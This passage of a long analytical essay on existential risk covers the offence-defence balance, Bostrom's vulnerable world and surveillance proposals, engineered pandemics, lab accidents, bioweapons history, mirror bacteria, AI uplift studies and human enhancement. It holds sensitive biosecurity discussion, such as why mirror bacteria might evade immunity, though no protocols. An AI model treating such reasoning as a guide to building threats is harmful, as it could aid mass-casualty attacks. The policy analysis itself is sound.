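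### What moves the balance between attack and defence

The damage a small group can do also depends on the people trying to stop it. The offence-defence balance describes how cheap and easy it is to attack with a technology, compared with defending against it. The idea comes from the study of war, and critics have complained that it has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann answer them in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining the balance as a ratio of costs. If an invader has to spend $3 million to take territory that the defender has protected with $1 million of forces, the balance is 3 to 1.

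Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, apply the idea to other kinds of attack and point out that the balance can shift as both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go round it, so extending the wall along the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful.

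Their second case is the search for unknown flaws in software. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones on average. This rises to 25 if both find 50%, and falls back to 9 if both find 90%. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses many of the flaws the attacker finds, and later helps the defender, who by then misses few. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same pattern may hold for defence against swarms of drones, but probably not for missile defence.

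A trend that favours the defender doesn't make the defender safe if one gap is enough for a catastrophe. If there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds 99% of them, the attacker will still have about one that the defender missed.

Small groups have much less money than states, which helps the defence. If protecting a target costs a thousand times as much as attacking it, a government with $10 billion can still afford to protect it from a group with $1 million. But the government has many targets to protect against many groups, its defences have to be ready before the attack, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

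Between states, a larger advantage for attack isn't always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is strong and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then spend heavily on weapons and fight large wars. When attack is much easier, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. This result gives little reassurance about the apocalyptic residual, whom the threat of retaliation doesn't deter.

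### Would people have to draw the black ball?

The urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable. If there is a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody will eventually draw it, and nobody can see its colour beforehand. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that invention is much less random than drawing balls from an urn. He proposes that researchers map the "tech tree", the way each technology depends on earlier ones, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares them to a good car mechanic, who can know which parts tend to fail without knowing every part in detail.

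Bostrom concedes part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and elastic bands between them, so that drawing one pulls out others. He argues that even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, and protective technologies should come first where possible. Ćirković's map would help with dangers that people can recognize before they have worked out the details. But, as in Szilard's dilemma, a good map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone looking for such an invention.

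Defences advance too, so the danger of a new technology can depend on what people have already invented. Bostrom's account allows for this, since a vulnerability ends once people can afford adequate protection. But he doubts that such protection will always be possible, and gives nuclear weapons as a case where it may not be.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse and who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg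 saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

More than a quarter of a century after Joy's essay, no individual has caused destruction on the scale he feared. This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would break the trend. Extrapolating from earlier explosives would not have predicted the atomic bomb, which broke the trend in explosives in 1945.

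### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

If a weapon were easy to make and impossible to defend against, somebody would have to stop every attempt before it succeeded. Bostrom describes how this might be done in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that record all the time. He calls it a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. Software checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

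Domestic surveillance would not stop states from attacking each other, so he thinks preventing Type-2a dangers would require global governance strong enough to overrule any state. Preventing some Type-1 dangers would require both surveillance and global governance. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put every other country at risk.

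Bostrom accepts that these powers could have terrible results. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow people to try anything else. A permanent regime of this kind that destroyed most of humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition, whereas the devastation in his hypothesis might not be. Someone who cared mainly about existential risk could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedy. For example, if the existential risk from Type-1 technologies were 4% this century and universal surveillance would halve it, surveillance would still increase the total risk if it added more than about a 2% chance of permanent tyranny.

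Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about these downsides, partly because they are well known. Hanson objects that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should also look for unfamiliar harms, and that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule could create more of the people it was supposed to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after her suffering in China's Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity. The effect is plausible, but a fictional example isn't evidence of how common it is.

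Bostrom warns that there might not be time to build a surveillance system once a black ball is in sight. A blogger could explain how to turn a newly published result into a weapon, leaving the authorities days or even hours to respond, while the system would take years to build. International agreement can take longer still, and decades of effort have produced only limited nuclear disarmament. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, although he admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism".

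To reduce that danger, any use of the system could require permission from each of several independent bodies, and officials could be given access only to the information they need. Bostrom also argues that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. That argument could be used to justify almost any surveillance scheme, and nobody has shown that the safeguards would hold for decades against a government that wanted to remove them.

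Bostrom treats this as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but leaves the overall judgement open. He suggests starting with narrower measures where black balls seem most likely to appear, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials and equipment. These measures carry much less risk of tyranny but would protect against only some of the dangers. Most of his examples come from biotechnology.

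## How could biotechnology cause an existential catastrophe?

Living things copy themselves, so a very small release can have very large effects. Apart from heritable changes to people, biotechnology could cause an existential catastrophe in two main ways. Somebody could release a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature, by accident or on purpose. Or researchers could build an organism so unlike existing life that the defences against ordinary microbes fail against it. Past accidents, experiments and weapons programmes provide evidence about the first danger. The case for the second rests mainly on a warning that 38 scientists published in December 2024 about "mirror bacteria", which nobody has made.

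### Why diseases seldom wipe out their hosts

*The role of infectious diseases in biological conservation* (Smith, Acevedo-Whitehouse and Pedersen, 2009) reports that disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500. One reason is that a pathogen that passes only from host to host can keep spreading only if each case causes at least one more, on average. As hosts die or become immune, the rest meet fewer infectious neighbours, and the outbreak usually ends before reaching them all.

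Evolution also tends to work against the deadliest strains. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced it, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and spread the virus to more rabbits. The surviving rabbits had also passed on some resistance. The tendency is weaker for pathogens that spread before the host falls ill or that survive outside the host, because killing the host does little to reduce their spread.

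A fungus that attacks amphibians is the most worrying exception. Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species and the presumed extinction of 90, though other researchers have questioned the data on some of those cases. Because the fungus infects many species, persists in water, and lives in some frogs without killing them, it doesn't die out when one of its hosts becomes rare.

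Engineering might weaken the usual limits on pathogens, because natural selection favours lethality only when it helps a pathogen spread. Someone who wanted to do harm could aim for a combination of properties that evolution rarely favours, or try to get round existing immunity. But some of the trade-offs may be basic biological constraints, which no designer could avoid. An engineered pathogen would also keep evolving after release, and milder variants might spread faster than the original.

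### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

A standard epidemic model gives a sense of how lethal such a pathogen would have to be. Suppose that everyone in the world mixes at random, nobody changes their behaviour and there is no vaccine or treatment. If each case infects R others at the start, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

When R is 5, z is 99.3%. For a world of 8 billion people, the number of survivors depends on R and on how many of the infected die:

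| Share of infected people who die | Survivors if R = 5 | Survivors if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 90% | 850 million | 800 million |
| 99% | 135 million | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 64 million | 8 million |
| 100% | 56 million | 360,000 |

Even a disease that killed 99% of those it infected would leave tens of millions of people alive. No known disease comes close to combining such lethality with easy spread. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it hardly ever passes from one person to another.

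The model also overestimates contact, since people don't mix at random and they isolate themselves when they are frightened. In 1918 American Samoa closed itself to shipping and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa, which did not, lost about a fifth of its people. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach islands, remote villages and ships before they cut themselves off, or else persist in animals or the environment until they reopened. It would have to kill practically everyone there, including anyone with unusual resistance, and vaccines, drugs, masks and filtered air would all have to fail. Several pathogens released together could overcome some of these obstacles, but the project would be much harder.

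A pandemic could cause civilization to collapse without killing everyone. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal et al., 2023) describes two ways a pandemic could be catastrophic. In a "wildfire" pandemic, fear and illness keep so many essential workers at home that food, water, power and policing fail. In a "stealth" pandemic, an infection without early symptoms reaches most of humanity before anyone recognizes the danger. In either case, hunger and violence could greatly increase the death toll.

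It is much harder to judge whether survivors would recover. European states survived the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europeans. But most Europeans then were farmers who could feed themselves, unlike most people in modern cities. Still, even 64 million survivors would outnumber everyone alive when the first cities appeared. A permanent collapse would need some further obstacle, such as a recurring pathogen or the shortage of accessible fuel that worried Bostrom.

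### Accidents

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950, although circulating influenza normally changes from year to year. The obvious explanation is that the virus had been frozen in the intervening decades. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, think a vaccine trial gone wrong is more likely than an escape from a laboratory, though nobody has proved either.

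On either account, scientific work probably started the 1977 pandemic. It was fairly mild because most people over about 26 had already been exposed to a similar virus. The outbreak is good evidence that an accident can spread a pathogen worldwide, but it provides little evidence about pathogens worse than natural ones, since this virus was natural and had circulated among people before.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The true cause became clear only after the Soviet Union fell, when Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip along the direction of the wind. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax almost never spreads between people. The case shows that a government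 can hide the cause of a serious accident for more than a decade, which weakens any system that relies on learning from errors.

Small containment failures are common. The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* reports hundreds of possible laboratory releases and one or two detected infections a year. Most releases of modified organisms cause no outbreak because the organisms are too fragile to survive outside the laboratory. This is reassuring about typical research, but the risk of a pandemic comes from the few laboratories that handle pathogens able to spread between people. The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 is still disputed, so the pandemic is not conclusive evidence of how large that risk is.

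### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified to make mice infertile had killed them instead. According to Bostrom, it killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. He concluded that researchers can make a dangerous virus without meaning to, and that medicine may not always keep up. He was also worried that the work soon appeared in the open literature.

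Mousepox doesn't infect people. The researchers also infected the mice directly, so the experiment measured how deadly the virus was, not how well it spread. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued the same year that existing research could have predicted the result. If they were right, the failure was in the review, and better review might catch the next case.

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, deliberately altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Supporters said the work would show health officials which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Critics said it created a danger that might never have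 arisen naturally. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details but then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

The experiments show that some of the barriers between a bird virus and a pandemic in mammals are lower than many scientists had assumed. But neither team is known to have made a virus that would have killed half of humanity. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died of it, and nobody knows how well it would have spread among people.

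The two sides were very far apart on the chance of an accident. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1-in-10,000 to 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's figure for his laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is unreliable for the same reason as the tiny probabilities quoted for collider disasters. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate depends on how far accident records from other laboratories apply to this one.

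The argument continues, but its terms have changed. The older American term was "dual use research of concern", meaning research that produces knowledge usable for good or harm. "Gain of function", meaning research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, has partly replaced it. The German Society for Virology declared in March 2025 that such work is an important part of virology and in most cases does not make a pathogen more harmful. In *German nonsense*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson calls the change of terms a trap. He has a point, because "most cases" includes a great deal of harmless research that nobody proposed to stop, while the disagreement is about a small number of experiments on viruses that might cause pandemics.

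### What states and terrorists have tried

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who left in 1992, said it had prepared smallpox and plague for use as weapons. Some of his claims are hard to check, but Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that the programme had existed.

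The Soviet bioweapons programme proves that a state can violate the Biological Weapons Convention on an industrial scale for years without being caught, and the convention still has no inspection system. There is no evidence that Soviet scientists made, or tried to make, anything that could end civilization. Armies want to win wars, and a contagious weapon can spread back to the country that used it, so states have a reason not to use one. That reason is weaker for a desperate government that wants a threat of last resort, and it does not prevent an accidental release.

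Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that believed an apocalypse was coming, had fewer reasons to hold back. In the early 1990s it had a lot of money, trained scientists among its members and several years without serious police attention. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax but is not known to have killed anyone with either. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain that does not cause disease. The sect turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people in the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

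Aum's failure is the best evidence that motive and money are not enough to make a biological weapon without practical skill, which the sect's scientists lacked. But this is a single case from three decades ago, and some of the mistakes were avoidable. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 worked as intended. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent them, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove it. If the FBI was right, the most capable attacker on record was an insider with the training that Aum's scientists did not have, though the anthrax he used does not spread between people.

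None of these cases involved an organism against which the usual limits on disease might not apply.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules, like hands, come in two mirror-image forms that can't be turned to match each other, a property called chirality. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. DNA and RNA contain "right-handed" building blocks, and proteins contain "left-handed" ones.

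Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. An enzyme that cuts a left-handed protein generally can't cut its mirror image, just as a left-hand glove doesn't fit a right hand. People can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which every such molecule was reversed. Its parts would fit together as well as a normal cell's, so in isolation it would behave the same way. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and a cell with only some of its molecules reversed would not work. Somebody would have to build it. Chemists can already make fairly long mirror DNA and some large mirror proteins, which are promising as medicines because the body is slow to break them down. But nobody has built even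 an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

Until recently, several laboratories wanted to make a mirror cell. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to design and safely deploy mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European funders supported related work. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, worked towards mirror cells and later became the first author of the warning against them. She now fears mirror bacteria because of the same properties that had made them look useful, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

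### The warning of December 2024

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, summarized a technical report of 299 pages. Their argument about infection runs as follows:

1. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. In a healthy person the immune system normally clears them.
2. Much of that clearance depends on handedness. Immune cells recognize bacteria partly through receptors that fit their molecules, and a mirror molecule may not fit.
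3. In people and other vertebrates, a second stage of the response relies on cutting the invader's proteins into pieces and displaying them to other immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut, and that they don't reliably lead the body to make antibodies.
4. A mirror bacterium that got in might therefore multiply unchecked, and unchecked growth inside the body may be fatal even if the bacterium has no special means of causing disease.

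Plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, though scientists know less about them. Many pathogens can infect only certain hosts because they have to match particular molecules in the host. A mirror bacterium would not need such a match, so it might infect a very wide range of species.

The same mismatch could protect a mirror bacterium outdoors. Viruses called phages kill vast numbers of bacteria, but they need their host's machinery to reproduce and could not use reversed machinery. Amoebae and other predators might not recognize a mirror bacterium as food or be able to digest it. Most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce would probably not work on it either. Once established, the bacterium could keep evolving and repeatedly infect people, crops and livestock.

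The resemblance to the amphibian fungus makes this an existential concern and not only a medical one. An infection that lives in soil, water and many different hosts doesn't fade as any one host becomes rare, and closing harbours gives little protection against it. Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not predict human extinction.

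They also doubt that safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it. Mirror phages and new drugs might protect some people and crops, but nobody could apply them to whole ecosystems. They conclude that nobody should create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse to support attempts. They would leave research on individual mirror molecules largely unrestricted.

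The group's composition adds some weight to this, because several of its members were arguing against their own research goals and most say they were sceptical at first. But it isn't independent confirmation. The evidence comes from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria, and nobody has observed how a whole mirror cell behaves.

### Would it thrive?

The main ecological objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most food in nature is chiral and much of it would have the wrong handedness. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that it would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, says that many of his colleagues once agreed. They changed their minds because some nutrients have no handedness, and these seem plentiful enough, outdoors and inside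 animals, for common bacteria to grow.

A made-up example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that a natural population of bacteria would double every day, but predators and phages kill half of it daily, so its numbers stay level. A mirror strain finds less food and takes three days to double, but predators and phages don't kill it. If nothing else does, it will grow about a thousandfold in a month. But if hunger, cold and sunlight kill more than about a fifth of it each day, it will die out. Ellington's disagreement with the warning is in effect about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured the rates that would settle it. The answer could also differ between habitats, and the bacterium would need only one suitable habitat to persist.

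Reversed handedness could also make the bacterium less harmful. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a meeting of British experts, points out that many bacteria cause disease by acting on particular molecules in the host, for example to enter its cells. A mirror bacterium might fail to do this for the same reason that the immune system might fail to notice it, and it is unknown which effect would be stronger. The experts added that the bacterium might still do harm as a cancer does, by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space.

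The immune system may also cope better than the warning suggests. A commenter on *biological risk from the mirror world*, a LessWrong post, sees a less than 1% chance that a mirror copy of a bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous to people than the original. He argues that the body can make antibodies to many artificial substances, and that ordinary bacteria already have some mirror amino acids in their cell walls. Ireland similarly notes that the sugar chains that immune systems use to tell self from non-self vary in handedness between species. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a mirror bacterium would be invisible to the immune system. The commenter's confidence is harder to justify, because the body may be able to make an antibody but not enough of it in time, and the experiments with mirror proteins are evidence against his view.

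Drugs might help patients, but nobody disputes that treating a forest would be impossible. The British experts thought that some existing antibiotics would work, while WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that only the few that have no handedness or contain both forms would. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, also suggest that few would work.

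Researchers could investigate much of this uncertainty experimentally without making a mirror organism. The same institute has listed possible tests, including one of whether immune cells respond to mirror versions of bacterial molecules. Its biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that this "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and funding. A clear immune response would considerably weaken the case for alarm, and it is odd that so many meetings have been held before anyone has run such a simple test.

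### What scientific bodies decided in 2025 and 2026

Ellington also objected to raising the alarm so early, comparing it to banning the transistor because of cybercrime that would emerge 30 years later. Most bodies that have since considered the matter have disagreed with him about the organism itself, though few have taken binding action.

In February 2025, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis, which Relman co-wrote, and supported its key findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have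 said they will not fund attempts to make mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025, at the request of a fund that some of the warning's authors had set up to continue the discussion. The proceedings, National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual opinions and no consensus. One participant said that significant evidence needed to judge the threat was lacking, and others asked for research to narrow the disagreement between experts. Ellington himself suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be a large step towards a working mirror cell.

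In February 2026 the World Health Organization said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and seemed to offer few benefits. No general moratorium was in force when Ireland reviewed the position that month. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on red lines. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published that summer, argues that a ban among allies alone could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent, so the United States should begin with other scientific powers, especially China. The National University of Singapore was due to hold another international conference in the autumn, on 28 September according to the news site kz24.news.

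Experts agree most readily about the finished organism, but they disagree about the steps towards it. A mirror ribosome could make useful drugs cheaply without any living cell. The British experts said that chemists can't at present make some promising mirror molecules in bulk, whereas WHO and Cuéllar and colleagues think that chemical methods can already do this or could soon. If the British experts are right, drawing a red line early would mean losing some useful medicines, and Ellington's complaint applies better to the ribosome than to the bacterium.

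There is time to debate the risk. The warning put mirror bacteria at least a decade away, a Think Global Health article by two of its authors gives a range of 10 to 30 years, and the estimate from the British meeting was "at least decades". Cuéllar and colleagues say that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce them sooner. Almost no terrorist group could afford that, so for now the actors who matter are governments and large funders. Mirror bacteria would be easier to build after the first success, which would show that it could be done and probably how.

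### Does artificial intelligence make it easier?

Aum Shinrikyo failed because it lacked practical skill, so an AI system that could supply that skill would remove a barrier. AI systems already do well on written tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44% of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

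The best direct evidence about practical work is less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use AI systems and the internet or a group that could use only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

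Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from about 9 percentage points in the internet group's favour to about 6 points in the AI group's favour, a range that includes a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a dramatic effect on beginners in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence against a modest effect. The AI systems it tested are now more than a year old, and it did not study trained biologists, who might gain more.

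AI can also design biological material directly. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs tested, 16 produced working viruses. Testbiotech, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, says in *AI-designed viruses created for the first time* that this raises serious questions about health and the environment. The researchers had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and they started from one of the smallest and best-understood viruses known. The result shows that a model can produce a working genome that doesn't exist in nature, but not that it can give a human virus chosen properties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that AI may speed up work on mirror molecules,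 where the obstacles are largely chemical.

The companies that build the most capable systems have become more cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These are developers' judgements of their own products. They don't contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues tested beginners, while Anthropic's statement is about groups that already have money and expertise, as Aum and the Soviet programme did to very different degrees.

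## Could changing human biology put humanity's future at risk?

A change to human biology spreads only through births or through other people choosing to make the same change, whereas a pathogen spreads by contact and harms people who never agreed to catch it, usually within days or weeks. Suppose doctors edit both copies of a gene in an embryo. If the resulting person and their children all have partners without the edit, every child will inherit one edited copy, but only about half of the grandchildren will. The edit won't become more common over time unless carriers have more children than other people. Any harm would therefore be slow, and somebody would have chosen the change, though not the descendants who inherited it. Such changes could threaten humanity's future only if very large numbers of people made similar ones, or if a few people's new abilities endangered everyone else.

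### What people can change now

Doctors can already edit the genes of a single patient, and these treatments pose no plausible existential risk. They usually change cells that play no part in reproduction, so a mistake is unlikely to reach the patient's children. In 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease and the first based on CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA at a chosen place. Doctors in Philadelphia later treated a baby with a custom-made therapy that changed one letter of DNA in his liver cells. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, such treatments can cost millions of dollars, and one patient died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus that delivered his therapy.

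Heritable genome editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and he went to prison for three years. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries have laws against heritable genome editing. It also describes two laboratory studies in which teams at Cambridge and Columbia used base editing, a more precise form of CRISPR, on human embryos. Base editing seemed to avoid the chromosome damage that older methods cause. But some embryos were mosaics, meaning only some of their cells had the intended edit, and both teams found unintended edits elsewhere in the DNA.

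At least two American start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working towards gene-edited babies. Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments, and Origin's chief executive hopes to persuade Congress to lift the ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

In embryo selection, a clinic tests several embryos made by in vitro fertilization (IVF) and the parents choose one, without any editing of its genes. Companies already offer to screen embryos for IQ and height as well as disease. The effect on IQ is probably small. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 points on average, though better genetic predictors would raise that figure. Parents may also have few suitable embryos to choose from. One couple interviewed by NPR wanted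 to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF produced only one embryo without it, and that pregnancy ended in miscarriage.

Cognitive enhancement means improving mental abilities beyond what treatment requires, through genetic changes, drugs or devices. The drugs have been unimpressive so far. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found small benefits from modafinil and methylphenidate. In a 2023 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people on such drugs put more effort into a difficult puzzle but did worse at it. Doctors routinely implant electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, but implants that link the brain to a computer are still mainly experimental and meant for people who are paralysed or cannot speak.

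### Cleverer people with the same motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, gives small groups and individuals the means to harm millions.
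3. In a very large population, some people will be immoral enough to want to.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this, or is likely to be able to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement aggravates the problem until people find and apply effective moral enhancement.

They concluded that if safe and effective moral enhancement became available, it should be compulsory.

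Harris called the first claim absurd. In 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a plane with 290 people aboard, probably saving them all in moments. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such chances are rare. A rescuer needs an existing threat and must be in a position to stop it, whereas almost any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. A life also depends on countless conditions, and removing one is enough to end it. Somebody might make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call "Ultimate Harm", but nobody could guarantee that it continues for ever. They are clearly right on this point.

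The argument is weaker when extended to cognitive enhancement, because cleverer people would also invent better defences. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that enhancement could help against pandemics and climate change. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that holding back cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu largely agree. They deny ever wanting a halt, and say that finding a biological means of moral improvement depends on further scientific progress.

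If everyone used embryo selection and it raised IQ by an average of 2.5 points, the proportion of people above 145 would rise by about 70%, assuming scores follow the usual bell curve. That could speed up science noticeably. But IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, less than 0.1% of births worldwide. If every one of those babies had gained 2.5 points, the number of people born that year who will score above 145 would have risen by only about 0.05%, and they would not start research until the 2040s. Drugs or implants could work faster, but none yet has a large effect.

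Moral enhancement would be a poor safeguard even if somebody invented it. In the earlier illustration, a million people each had a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If a perfect treatment reached 99% of them, the risk of a catastrophe over a century would still be 9.5%, and the people who intended harm would be the most likely to avoid treatment. That is why Persson and Savulescu want it to be compulsory. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, objects that the programme would have to be designed by people who have the present moral defects themselves. It is also not obvious what the treatment should change. Harris points out that a drug that dulled hostility might also dull the anger people rightly feel towards a torturer.

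An act of Ultimate Harm would be an existential catastrophe by any definition, but its immediate cause would be a weapon. Enhancement would contribute only by making that weapon available sooner.

### Equality and freedom

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, a combination of reason, emotion and moral feeling that he called "Factor X". He worried that if some families redesigned their children, the enhanced might claim greater rights, and others might no longer have grounds to refuse. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt she had a similar fear, that the children of the rich might be "curated" while poor children became unable to compete in a democracy.

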